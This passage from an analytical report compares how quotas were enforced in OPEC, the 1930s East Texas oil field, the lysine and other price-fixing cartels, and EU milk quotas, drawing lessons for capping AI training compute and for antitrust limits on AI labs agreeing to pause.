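In a hypothetical example, members can together pump 40 million barrels a day and agree to pump 32 million, divided in proportion to capacity. A member with a capacity of 4 million gets a quota of 3.2 million. If it adds 1 million of capacity and the others add none, its quota rises to about 3.9 million and the others lose about 0.7 million between them. Members therefore have a reason to build capacity they cannot fully use, and to overstate the capacity they have. Extra capacity also makes cheating more tempting,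 because a member can exceed its quota by more.

Baselines have lagged behind investment. According to Semafor's *The UAE's OPEC exit is no surprise*, the UAE refused in 2021 to extend a production cut because its baseline still reflected its 2018 output, before it had spent billions of dollars on new capacity. Its energy minister complained that the formula penalised the country for expanding. In June 2024 OPEC granted it a higher baseline of 3.5 million barrels a day, but its capacity had grown again by then. Connelly reports that the UAE used 73 percent of its capacity in 2021 and only 66 percent in 2025, when Saudi Arabia used 77 percent and Kuwait 84 percent. By the spring of 2026 the UAE's state oil company, ADNOC, put its capacity at 4.85 million barrels a day, against a quota of just under 3.5 million.

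To settle such disputes, OPEC+ agreed to have outside consultants assess how much each member could produce and to base the 2027 quotas on the results. The UAE left before the consultants had finished.

### The UAE leaves

The UAE announced its exit from OPEC on 28 April 2026 and left on 1 May, ending 59 years of membership, according to Energy News Network's *United Arab Emirates quits OPEC* (2026). The German broadcaster DW quoted the UAE's energy minister as saying that the country "wanted to be unconstrained by any groups".

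It had a good deal to gain in normal times. If it could sell 4.85 million barrels a day instead of 3.45 million, its revenue would fall only if the price dropped by more than 29 percent, ignoring the cost of pumping the extra oil. DW also quotes an analyst who thinks oil demand is close to its peak. If so, oil left in the ground today may be worth less later. In the retaliation condition, this lowers the value a member puts on future cooperation.

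Oil was only part of the reason. Halabi and colleagues describe years of growing tension with Saudi Arabia over Yemen, Sudan and relations with Israel, and the war made that tension worse. The war also weakened the usual deterrent, because Saudi Arabia could hardly flood the market while the strait was closed.

The UAE's output then recovered quickly. The figures below are in millions of barrels a day. The quota shown for June and September is the one that would have applied to the UAE in May.

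| Month in 2026 | UAE output | Whose count | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.90 | Halabi and colleagues | 3.41 |
| June | 4.1 | IEA | 3.45 |
| September | 3.92 | OPEC's secondary sources | 3.45 |
| September | 4.4 | IEA | 3.45 |

Most of this recovery had nothing to do with leaving. In March, while still a member, the UAE was pumping 1.5 million barrels a day less than its quota allowed. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites a Wood Mackenzie analysis, which found that the conflict had shut down close to 2 million barrels a day of the country's offshore production and would limit any increase in 2026 whether or not it was a member. The UAE could have returned to 3.45 million barrels a day without exceeding its quota, so only the oil above that level can be a result of the exit. In September that was 470,000 barrels a day by OPEC's count and about 950,000 by the IEA's, or between a quarter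 and two-fifths of the rise since March. Both figures are upper limits, because the UAE could also have exceeded its quota as a member.

As a rough comparison, Bloomberg reports that in June neighbouring Saudi Arabia pumped 7.3 million barrels a day, Iraq 2 million and Kuwait 1.4 million, all far below their quotas. The war held them back, so the UAE's lead over them came from finding ways to ship its oil. The UAE used its own large fleet and hired extra supertankers, many of which sailed with their transponders switched off. It also moved oil from ship to ship to get it past the strait.

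Analysts quoted by MarineLink disagree about the rest. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects attributes the high output mainly to the UAE's willingness to take risks earlier than its neighbours, while Rahul Choudhary of Rystad Energy thinks that leaving OPEC clearly helped. Peacetime output will be a better test of the quota's effect. The IEA expects the UAE to pump more than 5 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. If it does so once the strait is fully open, the old quota must have held back a lot of oil.

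The September counts differ by about 480,000 barrels a day, slightly more than the UAE's entire excess over its old quota according to OPEC's figures. The difference may be partly due to tankers that hide their positions, which makes exports harder to track. ADNOC told Reuters that the data were wrong but offered no figures of its own. By both counts, the UAE was still well above its old quota.

The remaining members have stayed together, but the dispute over capacity has moved to Iraq. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq called this too low, and Kazakhstan said the same of its own figure. Iraq wants a quota of 5.9 million, according to Reuters' *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026). That is a million more than the consultants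 think it can pump, so the quota would not limit Iraq's output.

At its meeting on 29 November 2026, OPEC+ put off using the assessment and published no list of quotas for the coming year. Delegates said that existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter, and the group plans to return to the subject by June 2027. The next day Iraq's oil ministry denied any intention to leave and called its objection to the assessment "purely technical", according to Reuters' *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership* (2026). Outside experts had produced the assessment, but OPEC+ decides by consensus, so a member that disliked the result could still keep the group from using it.

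### The parallel with compute

Outsiders' estimates of training compute could likewise be accurate enough to reveal cheating without stopping it. Estimates of the UAE's oil output differed by 12 percent, and an error that size would hardly matter if a developer had used three times the compute a cap allowed. But Kazakhstan has kept exceeding its quota even though its overproduction has been public for years.

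A member whose capacity outgrows its quota may also leave. A state or company that kept buying chips under a fixed compute cap would have more and more to gain from leaving, as the UAE did while its idle capacity grew. The pressure to leave might build more slowly than with oil, because chips that may not train a frontier model can still earn money by serving customers, whereas an idle well earns nothing. The 15 percent share cap that Larsen and Dean propose would relieve some of the pressure, since a company's allowance for research would grow with its stock of chips. But it would also give every company a reason to keep buying chips, just as OPEC's baselines give its members a reason to keep adding capacity.

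## Texas oil in the 1930s: quotas on firms backed by law

The Texas Railroad Commission, the model for OPEC, had powers that OPEC lacks. It could take a producer to court, and the state could send police or soldiers. Yet for four years it could not make the producers of the East Texas oil field keep to their quotas. It succeeded in 1935, after a federal law let officials stop illegal oil on its way out of the field.

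### A field with a thousand operators

The prospector C. M. Joiner struck oil near Henderson, Texas, on 3 October 1930. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*, the field was the largest yet found. It was 43 miles long and at its peak supplied 37 percent of American oil. Many small landowners owned the land above it and leased it to different firms. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) counts more than 1,000 firms and 10,000 wells there by early 1933.

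Under the rule of capture in American law, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface. Underground, oil moves towards places where wells have lowered the pressure. A firm could therefore draw oil from under its neighbours' land by pumping fast, and it lost oil to them if it held back. Fast pumping also used up the pressure that drove oil to the surface, which left much of the oil trapped in the rock.

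A firm that owned most of a field would bear most of that loss itself, so it had reason to pump slowly, but a firm with a few acres bore almost none of it. Libecap and Wiggins describe seven firms with 94 acres between them that produced 50,000 barrels a day, mostly from under other people's leases. That was about 500 barrels an acre, compared with a field average of 10. Small operators kept producing even when prices were low, because once they had paid for a well, the oil flowed up by itself and they still gained by selling it for a few cents a barrel.

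The commission responded with prorationing. It set a daily total for the field and divided it among the wells, giving each an "allowable". The first order for East Texas, in April 1931, limited the field to 90,000 barrels a day, with the limit to rise to 130,000 over several months. Operators promptly persuaded a court to block the order. By August the field was producing 738,000 barrels a day.

### Courts, troops and hot oil

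In the summer of 1931 a federal court ruled in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission* that Texas law let the commission prevent physical waste of oil but not restrict output to support the price. The legislature met in special session and kept that limit on the commission's power. On 14 August about 1,200 producers met in Tyler and voted unanimously to ask the governor for martial law. Three days later he ordered in 1,100 National Guard soldiers, who had shut down the whole field by noon the next day.

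The commission reopened the field in September with a limit of 400,000 barrels a day and no more than 225 barrels from any well. The price rose almost overnight from 2 cents a barrel to 85, which made oil produced above the limit, known as "hot oil", far more valuable. Producers built fake houses around wells and fitted hidden valves that diverted oil past the meters into secret tanks, according to KUT's *The Disconnect*. Many of the commission's investigators took bribes to ignore it, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

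In February 1932 a federal judge ruled that the governor had no right to impose martial law. The troops could still keep the peace but could not enforce quotas. Court injunctions suspended all 19 of the commission's prorationing orders that year. In June, 90 percent of East Texas operators signed a request to bring back quotas, and in November the legislature allowed the commission to limit output to market demand. Many producers then complied, but others kept producing as before.

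Estimates of the amount of hot oil vary because much of it was never recorded. The table's March figures come from estimates printed at the time in the *Oil and Gas Journal*, a trade weekly, and the May figure is the peak that Libecap and Wiggins give.

| Date in 1933 | Legal limit, barrels a day | Output, barrels a day | Excess over quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March, reported output only | 400,000 | 631,000 | 58% |
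| 25 March, with unreported output | 400,000 | 779,000 | 95% |
| 30 March | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 150% |
| May | about 850,000 | 1,074,000 | 26% |

According to the March estimates, producers left about 19 percent of their output unreported and openly declared most of what they produced above the quota. The improvement in May came from the commission roughly doubling the quota. Crude oil sold for as little as 4 cents a barrel that month, and saboteurs had been dynamiting pipelines.

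In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act. Section 9(c) allowed the president to ban interstate and foreign trade in oil produced above a state's limits, and Franklin Roosevelt did so on 11 July. By the end of September East Texas crude sold for $1 a barrel. But producers kept pumping hot oil. In the autumn of 1934 Time's *Boiling Oil* put the amount at 100,000 barrels a day or more. That was about a fifth of legal output, if the limit then was between its June 1933 level of 550,000 barrels a day and its early 1937 level of 450,000.

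In July and August 1934, oil companies also tried to keep surplus gasoline from depressing the market by buying it from East Texas refiners, with the government's approval. But refiners made more illegal gasoline while the companies were buying the legal kind, and the companies gave up.

### From the well to the railway

In the Senate Finance Committee hearings published as *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937), Ernest Thompson, one of the three railroad commissioners, explained that inspectors had begun by checking each well, but this became impossible once there were five or six thousand. The commission then began monitoring tank cars, pipelines and trucks. It banned moving oil in Texas without a certificate, known as a tender, showing which well had produced it and on what day. Officials kept an account for each producer and counted every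 shipment against it.

Texas threatened railroads with a penalty of $1,000 a day if they carried oil without a certificate, but the federal Interstate Commerce Commission could impose a $1,000 penalty if they refused a shipment. Texas had no power over trade between states, so it needed federal help to stop uncertified oil from crossing state lines.

A Federal Tender Board began work in October 1934 in Kilgore, in the middle of the field. State officials decided which oil was legal, and no carrier could accept oil bound for another state without the board's certificate. The board followed the advice of the commission's chief enforcement officer, Captain E. N. Stanley, who knew the notorious smugglers. He passed about one application in seven. Time reports that one smuggler paid a fine of 7½ cents a barrel on tens of thousands of barrels of illegal oil. Crude sold for about $1 a barrel, so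 the fine worked like a small tax. The smuggler then obtained a state court order for a certificate, but Stanley told the board to refuse him.

The board had been open for less than three months when the U.S. Supreme Court removed its legal basis in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935). The justices objected that Congress had let the president decide whether to ban shipments of hot oil without setting any policy or standard to guide him. They did not rule out a ban by Congress itself.

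Congress did so 46 days after the decision, in the Connally Hot Oil Act of 22 February 1935. The act made it a crime to ship "contraband oil", meaning oil produced above a state's limits, out of that state. Gasoline made from such oil was also contraband, so refining the oil did not make it legal to ship. The president could require certificates for any area and set up a board to issue them.

Under the act, a railroad that refused to carry oil that had no certificate owed the shipper no damages. A railroad that carried oil with a valid-looking certificate could not be prosecuted unless it had reason to suspect fraud. The safest course for a railroad was therefore always to demand a certificate. An innocent buyer with a valid-looking certificate could also keep the oil if it later proved illegal.

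The maximum fine was only $2,000, the price of about 2,000 barrels, although a judge could add six months in prison. Under the fine condition, a fine that small would not deter someone with 10,000 barrels to sell. Courts could also confiscate the whole shipment, which was a greater danger to the seller. Texas had a similar law for oil within the state and raised $156,000 by selling one confiscated batch of 156,000 barrels. Thompson said another two or three million barrels sat in tanks under the commission's seal because their owners could not move them.

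In the year to mid-1936, the federal officials received 6,207 applications and approved 96 percent of them. They withheld approval from about 1 percent of the oil. Enforcement cost about a tenth of a cent per barrel and employed 78 people, for a field with about 22,000 wells. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, told the Senate Finance Committee that refusals were few because the checks were thorough, and people no longer sought approval for oil they could not account for. He added that the figure did not indicate how much contraband would move if the checks stopped.

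Thompson said that hot oil had "just about disappeared". Both men wanted Congress to make the act permanent, so they had reason to praise it, and neither estimated how much hot oil remained. The certificates were also limited because they identified the well the oil came from but not where the bottom of the well was. Years later, Time reported that investigators in the same field were finding case after case of operators who had drilled slanted wells to steal oil.

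### Who gained and who paid

Large and small firms had disagreed about quotas from the start. Libecap and Wiggins identified more than 50 firms that sued over prorationing in East Texas or appeared on lists of violators between 1931 and 1933, and only one was among the field's 24 largest. The count may understate large companies' role in evading the quotas, because it leaves out firms that quietly bought hot oil. Ickes suspected that some companies were buying it while calling for quotas.

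The number of firms also mattered. In the Yates field in west Texas, six firms agreed on private quotas within two months of the discovery and kept to them. Across five fields, Libecap and Wiggins find that private agreements succeeded only where ownership was as concentrated as if about five equal-sized firms shared the field. State enforcement worked in fields with the equivalent of 10 to 14 such firms. East Texas started with the equivalent of 65, and before the federal controls only troops could hold down its output.

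To win over the small firms, the commission gave every well the same daily quota, however much land surrounded it, so a firm could raise its total quota by drilling more wells. At 225 barrels a day and 85 cents a barrel, a well that cost $26,000 to drill earned back its cost in about 136 days, before royalties and running expenses. But a new well added nothing to the field's legal output, because the commission cut the quota for every well to make room for it. By December 1932 the quota per well had fallen from 225 barrels a day to 37.

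To protect high-cost producers, Texas law also guaranteed 40 barrels a day to wells that needed a pump. By then a free-flowing well was allowed only 37 barrels, so firms spent $3,500 a well on pumps they did not need. The exemption left less of the field's total for everyone else, so owners of the best wells had to produce less. Smith and Libecap (2001) conclude in *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* that political pressure for quotas of this kind favoured high-cost producers across Texas and reduced the total profit from restricting output.

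Engineers told a congressional committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the East Texas field. The committee reported that the quota rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 more. At $26,000 each, the additional wells cost about $600 million. The economist Morris Adelman estimated in 1964 that prorationing added $4 billion a year to the cost of producing oil nationwide.

The waste without quotas might have been worse. East Texas produced 12 million barrels in 15 days of almost uncontrolled pumping in the spring of 1933, and reservoir pressure fell by 65 pounds. Under the quotas that followed, the field produced 526 million barrels over three and a half years with about the same loss of pressure. Thompson expected slower pumping to double the oil that firms could recover, from two billion barrels to four. At the 1937 price of about $1.20, the extra oil would be worth $2.4 billion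 before the cost of producing it, or four times what the unnecessary wells cost. According to industry estimates from the late 1940s, prorationing in four states prevented 100,000 needless wells a year, because it removed much of the incentive to race neighbours for the same oil.

Smith and Libecap date the wider system of quotas among oil-producing states from 1933 to 1972. In its later years, the system also depended on federal limits on cheap foreign oil. According to World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities*, the government gave refineries import tickets for 20 percent of their needs. The Texas Observer (1982) reports that at the strictest point in the 1960s, Texas wells could produce on only eight or nine days a month. The quotas became unnecessary when demand outgrew supply in the early 1970s, and from 1973 the Railroad Commission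 let wells produce as much as they could without harming the field.

### The parallel with compute

A limit on hundreds of firms became enforceable in East Texas once the law made unlicensed oil hard to move. For training compute, the equivalent would be a licence to sell, ship or install advanced AI chips, nearly all of which come from a few factories. A licence on finished models would be much weaker because they can spread over the internet. A chip law could also treat shippers and data-centre operators as the Connally Act treated railroads, protecting those that refuse unlicensed chips and penalising those that knowingly accept them.

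## Private cartels: how rival firms policed secret sales quotas

Texas could eventually rely on courts and federal officials to enforce its quotas. Quota agreements between private companies are usually illegal, and the companies have to hide them from customers and prosecutors. Some of these cartels have still kept their members close to quota for years. They collected sales figures from every member and made those that sold too much compensate the rest.

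One of the best-documented cases is the cartel in lysine, an amino acid that farmers feed to pigs and chickens to make them grow. Buyers choose between suppliers almost entirely on price. Until 1991 three companies made all of the world's lysine: Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan, and Sewon of South Korea. They fixed prices from time to time, according to the appeals judge Kanne (2000) in *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*. Then the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) opened the world's largest lysine plant, a second Korean company, Cheil, entered the market, and the price fell to about 70 cents a pound.

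### From a price agreement to quotas

In June 1992 ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in Mexico City, partly to stay out of reach of American law. They agreed to raise the price to $1.05 a pound by October and $1.20 by December, but they did not agree on how to divide the market. ADM wanted a third of it, which Ajinomoto thought was far too much. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) reports that the price rose to about $1 and then collapsed to 68 cents by March 1993. Executives later testified that without sales quotas each company had a reason to undercut the agreed price, and the others then had to match it.

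In October 1993 ADM's vice chairman, Michael Andreas, met a senior Ajinomoto executive in California and threatened to flood the market unless the companies agreed on how to divide it. He accepted less than a third of the market in return for a large part of its future growth. The companies fixed quotas for 1994 at a meeting in Tokyo that December, and Cheil joined the following March. The table combines Kanne's account with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001), which found that the companies had also broken European law.

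| Company | Quota for 1994, tonnes | Market share offered for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 84,000 | 33% |
| ADM | 67,000 | 27% |
| Kyowa | 46,000 | 19% |
| Sewon | 34,000 (it claimed 37,000) | 14% (it refused) |
| Cheil | 17,000 | 7% |

Every month each company reported its sales to Kanji Mimoto, a manager at Ajinomoto, who compiled a scorecard for the cartel's meetings. A company that exceeded its quota for the year had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs.

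These purchases removed the gain from cheating. In an invented example, lysine costs $1,500 a tonne to make and the cartel's price is $2,500. One company secretly offers a discount of $100 a tonne and sells 1,000 tonnes above its quota, earning an extra $900,000. At the end of the year, it must buy 1,000 tonnes from a rival at the full price. It can then make 1,000 tonnes less itself, so the purchase costs it a net $1 million, leaving it $100,000 worse off than if it had kept to its quota. Mimoto testified that since the other manufacturers guaranteed each company's volume, "lowering the price is very silly".

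A cartel in citric acid, which food and drink makers use, had a similar system from 1991 to 1995. According to Harrington, by the end of 1991 the German company Haarmann & Reimer had sold so far over its quota that it was required to buy 7,000 tonnes from ADM. It was reluctant to do so until an executive of the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, who chaired the cartel, warned that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on. Members of the vitamins cartel tried to avoid such disputes by watching the monthly figures and asking any company that was ahead of its quota to slow down.

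### Why a company might report honestly

Year-end purchases give a company that has exceeded its quota a reason to lie about its sales. In the example, a company that hid its extra 1,000 tonnes would keep the $900,000. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) shows how a cartel could make honest reporting worthwhile even if no company can see another's prices or sales.

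In their model, a company pays a fixed sum, z, for every tonne it reports, and the other members share the payment equally. When a company takes a sale from a rival, it therefore pays z and also loses its share of what the rival would have paid. In a cartel of n companies, this adds up to

z + z/(n − 1) = nz/(n − 1).

With five companies and a payment of $1,000, taking a tonne from a rival costs a company $1,250, so it has much less to gain from undercutting.

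To discourage lying, the cartel is more likely to break up into ordinary competition when the total of all the reports is low. Let L be what a company would lose if the cartel broke up, and let a be the amount by which hiding one tonne raises the chance of a break-up. Leaving aside the delay before the loss, honest reporting pays if

a × L ≥ z.

Hiding 1,000 tonnes saves the company $1 million in payments. If a break-up would cost it $200 million, it gains nothing by lying if the lie raises the chance of a break-up by at least half a percentage point. Companies have no reason to exaggerate their sales either, because a break-up also becomes more likely if the reported total is more than the market could have bought.

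As in Green and Porter's model, weak demand can bring back ordinary competition even when nobody has cheated. If demand varies too much, this happens so often that the cartel is hardly worth preserving. Harrington and Skrzypacz consider a simple case in which every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely. The maximum must then be less than n/(n − 2) times the minimum, where n is the number of companies. That limit is 3 for three companies but only 1.67 for five, as in lysine. If everyone knows the size of the market, the problem largely disappears, because when reported sales don't add up to that size, somebody must have lied, though the total doesn't show who.

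The threat of a price war would not be enough without the payments from companies that sold too much to those that sold too little. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) showed in *Collusion under monitoring of sales* that when companies can see each other's sales but not their prices, punishments that fall equally on all members cannot sustain any collusion.

The model matches how these cartels collected reports and made payments, but its rule for when they break up is an assumption. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that members discussed in advance what would end the agreement. *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* examined 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered and found that those using reports and payments lasted no longer than the others. Cartels may adopt the system because they are already having trouble, which would hide any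 benefit. When the paper corrected statistically for this selection, its results were consistent with the prediction that the system makes cartels last longer.

### When nobody can check the reports

In January 1995 the lysine producers compared their 1994 sales with their quotas and concluded that the differences were small. No independent auditor had checked the figures, and at least two of the producers had reported falsely. Cheil later told the European Commission that it had continually understated its sales, but it was defending itself in a cartel case and had reason to play down its cooperation with the cartel. The evidence against Ajinomoto, which compiled the other producers' figures, is stronger because it comes from a memo of January 1994. Harrington cites an account of the memo in which the company hid 3,500 tonnes, about 4 percent of its 1994 quota, from the cartel's auditors.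 One line read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business."

Distrust of the figures also contributed to the cartel's worst dispute. Past sales affected the quotas, so a company could get a larger quota by exaggerating its earlier sales. Sewon would accept 34,000 tonnes only if an audit confirmed what Ajinomoto and Kyowa said they had sold in 1992. It wanted one accounting firm to examine every company, while the Japanese companies wanted to use their own accountants. They never agreed, and Sewon insisted on 37,000 tonnes.

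In August 1994 Sewon demanded a quota of 50,000 tonnes for 1995, and for a time it stopped sending in its sales figures. ADM threatened to sell five times as much in Korea and to push the price down to $1.30 a kilogram, when Sewon was budgeting for $2.20. Sewon agreed to keep to the cartel's prices but not to its quota. By April 1995 it was selling more than its share, and the members had cut their agreed European price from 5.30 German marks a kilogram in early 1994 to 4.50. A weak dollar also contributed to the cut by drawing cheap American lysine into Europe. An audit might not have prevented the dispute, because Sewon was already expanding its plant to make 50,000 tonnes a year.

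The German company Hoechst exposed false reports in the cartel for sorbates, a group of food preservatives. It compared the sales that four Japanese producers had declared with Japan's official export figures, which were higher. Members called the difference "grey material". The Japanese producers could not check Hoechst in the same way because they had no access to the German statistics.

Other cartels paid for audits or allowed inspections. Swiss accountants checked the citric acid cartel's figures every year. When an employee of AWA, a maker of carbonless paper, doubted a rival's sales figures, the rival let him audit them on its premises. But Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that an invoice can prove a company made a sale, while nothing can prove it made no others. An auditor who sees only the documents a company chooses to show can easily miss hidden sales.

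### How long cartels last and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many earlier studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, while others survive for five to ten years and a few for decades. A later sample of international cartels from the 1990s lasted eight years on average, according to Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*.

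Cheating ends cartels less often than Stigler's theory would suggest. Levenstein and Suslow's review found that cartels most often end because of new competitors or disagreements over how to divide the market. The lysine producers' quarrel with Sewon was one such disagreement. In citric acid, Chinese producers expanded so fast that the cartel's share of world output fell from 70 percent to 52 percent between 1992 and 1994, and its members began accusing each other of cheating. Cartels sometimes paid to keep outsiders' output off the market. Hoffmann-La Roche and the German company BASF arranged to buy half of an American producer's vitamin B2 capacity in 1993 and shared the cost in proportion to their quotas.

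In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They separated the cartels that authorities shut down from those that ended on their own. A third of the cartels had a plan for compensating members that sold less than their share, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to end on their own. Retaliation may have caused some of these break-ups, but members also retaliate most when a cartel is already failing.

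Members close to bankruptcy were also too impatient to keep colluding, as the retaliation condition predicts. The evidence on interest rates, which should also affect patience, is mixed. Changes in market rates made no difference to the otherwise stable cartels among the 81. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a study of more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that high real interest rates made break-ups more likely.

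These samples are mostly cartels that authorities caught, and, as Stigler noted, fragile cartels are more likely to be discovered. Prosecutors may also have ended some that would otherwise have lasted much longer. Most published estimates of the share of cartels that authorities uncover fall between 10 and 33 percent, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, though many rely on old data. At those detection rates, the fine condition requires a penalty of three to ten times the gain. ADM's American fine for lysine was $70 million, about a third of its worldwide lysine sales in 1995. Andreas and another executive also received two-year prison sentences, which the appeals court considered too short.

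### Informants and leniency

The lysine cartel ended because of an informant who had not meant to expose it. Mark Whitacre, the head of ADM's lysine business, was embezzling millions of dollars from the company. To cover this up, he invented a story about a Japanese saboteur contaminating the lysine plant. ADM's chief executive believed him and contacted the government, and the FBI investigated. When agents asked to tap Whitacre's phone, he realised they would discover the lie, so he confessed to it and agreed to help them investigate price-fixing. For two and a half years he secretly recorded the cartel's meetings and calls while continuing to steal from ADM. The FBI raided the companies' American offices on 27 June 1995.

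Instead of waiting for such an accident, authorities can offer a leniency programme, under which the first member to confess and supply evidence can avoid some or all of its fine. Suppose a company expects to earn another $30 million from a cartel whether or not it is caught, and would be fined $50 million if it is. With a 20 percent chance of being caught, it expects to gain $20 million by staying silent. If it then decides that another member will probably confess, and raises its estimate to 80 percent, it expects to lose $10 million. Confessing first becomes the better choice, and the other members can make the same calculation.

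The lysine case shows how offering leniency helps prosecutors after a cartel has ended. After the raids, Ajinomoto began destroying evidence in Tokyo. In July 1996, immediately after the European Commission published its offer of reduced fines, Ajinomoto promised to cooperate fully. Kyowa and Sewon later cooperated too. Canada fined ADM 16 million Canadian dollars and gave Kyowa immunity.

There is less evidence that leniency makes cartels break up sooner. Levenstein and Suslow find that the risk of a break-up rose significantly after 1995, but authorities were also stepping up prosecution of international cartels at the time, so leniency may not be the cause. In their study of American cases, a stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect. These results are hard to interpret because leniency also changes which cartels authorities find. If it exposes long-lived cartels, the average recorded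 lifespan may rise even as cartels become less stable.

### Could AI companies agree on a limit?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them.

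A promise to stop training more powerful models could fall into this category. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in the online publication Lawfare, that a court might treat such a pact as an illegal output restriction, and that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against it.

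Felstead illustrates the risk with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if one failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause similar work. The legal risk would be small if each company decided for itself whether to pause, because section 1 applies only to agreements, but much greater under a formal pact. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be safer than a pact, though one company's failed test would still restrict its rivals. He sees a basic conflict, because the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help to prove that competitors made an agreement.

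Appealing to safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that courts might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and could face triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state governments.

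A court might view a compute cap differently from the pauses Felstead discusses, because a cap restricts an input. The 15 percent share cap that Larsen and Dean propose could increase the supply of existing AI services, since companies would have more computing power left for customers. That would give the companies a better argument under the rule of reason. But Felstead also counts limits on product development as output restrictions, and the cap is meant to slow development.

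A government could remove most of the legal risk by imposing the limit itself. If a statute required developers to stop at a given threshold, Felstead writes, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a statute. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead considers smaller changes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects many joint research projects from the strictest antitrust treatment, but it excludes agreements that limit output. Congress could add a narrow exception for limits that respond to a specific danger, expire after a set time and are open to review. The Justice Department could also say in advance how it views a particular proposal. This would give companies some reassurance but would not stop state governments from suing.

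American permission for an agreement between rival firms would not protect them from competition law abroad. The European Commission applied its competition law to American, Japanese and Korean lysine producers, even though they had made many of their agreements outside Europe.

Courts also have good reason to be suspicious. The lysine producers drew up a fake agenda for one meeting that listed animal rights and the environment. Felstead warns that a safety exemption could likewise become a cover for ordinary collusion. Such collusion would be harder to hide if a public regulator set the limit and saw the reports.

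Rival AI companies could monitor each other's training compute if each could check the others' reports through an independent audit or against outside records, as Hoechst did with Japanese export statistics. But unless a government required or permitted the limit, those reports and audits could be used as evidence against the companies in an antitrust case.

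## Milk quotas in Italy and Canada: the same rule, enforced and not enforced

The lysine producers could hide sales because only the seller and the customer knew about them. Milk is much harder to hide. Cows produce it every day, it spoils quickly, and it is too heavy and cheap for most farmers to store or carry far. Tankers take most of it to a limited number of dairies, which measure every delivery because they pay for it. The dairies are therefore a choke point, with records of how much each farm delivered.

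The European Union (EU) set quotas for dairy farms from 1984 to 2015, and Canada still does. Under both sets of rules, milk above the quota was worthless to the farmer. Canadian farmers who overproduce lose the money from the extra milk, but in Italy thousands of farmers overproduced for years and the state paid the penalty for them.

### How the European levy worked

The EU introduced milk quotas because its farmers were producing far more than the market could absorb. The European Court of Auditors' *Have the management instruments applied to the market in milk* (2009) explains that each member state received a national quota for deliveries to dairies and divided it among its farms. A second quota covered milk farmers sold directly to consumers. A country that exceeded either national quota owed the EU a levy on the excess.

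As the European Ombudsman (2000) describes, dairies and other buyers had to record every delivery from April to March, withhold the levy from farmers who were over quota, and pass it to the state, which owed it to the EU. If a state failed to pay, the European Commission deducted the sum from the farm subsidies it advanced to that country, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld this practice.

The levy was large enough to deter anyone who had to pay it. In 2007/08 it was €27.83 per 100 kilograms. According to the auditors, EU farms produced 148 million tonnes of milk a year, worth about €41 billion, which works out at €27.70 per 100 kilograms. A farmer who paid the levy on extra milk therefore earned nothing from it and still had to feed the cows, whereas one who escaped the levy kept the full price.

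Most member states brought their production into line with their quotas fairly quickly after 1984. In most years between 1995/96 and 2004/05, the 15 countries then in the EU exceeded their combined delivery quota by less than 1 percent. According to the auditors, the limit was easier to accept because it was higher than demand within the EU. Taxpayers kept paying to dispose of surplus butter and milk powder for 20 years. The auditors had earlier found that consumers paid twice as much for milk as they would have in a more open market (Cronin 2001).

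Poland passed its levy on to the farmers who had caused it. In 2014/15, the last year of the quotas, Poland exceeded its national quota by 580 million kilograms, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1441 of 30 June 2017* (2017). It owed 660 million zlotys, or about €153 million, and charged farmers 91 zlotys for every 100 kilograms above their own quotas. At that rate, the farmers who overproduced must have exceeded their quotas by about 725 million kilograms together. Other farmers had left about 145 million kilograms of quota unused, which reduced the bill for everyone over quota. These figures don't show how promptly farmers paid. Countries such as the United Kingdom and Sweden are a weaker comparison because they were using less and less of their quotas by 2008 and so had little to enforce.

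### Italy's unpaid bill

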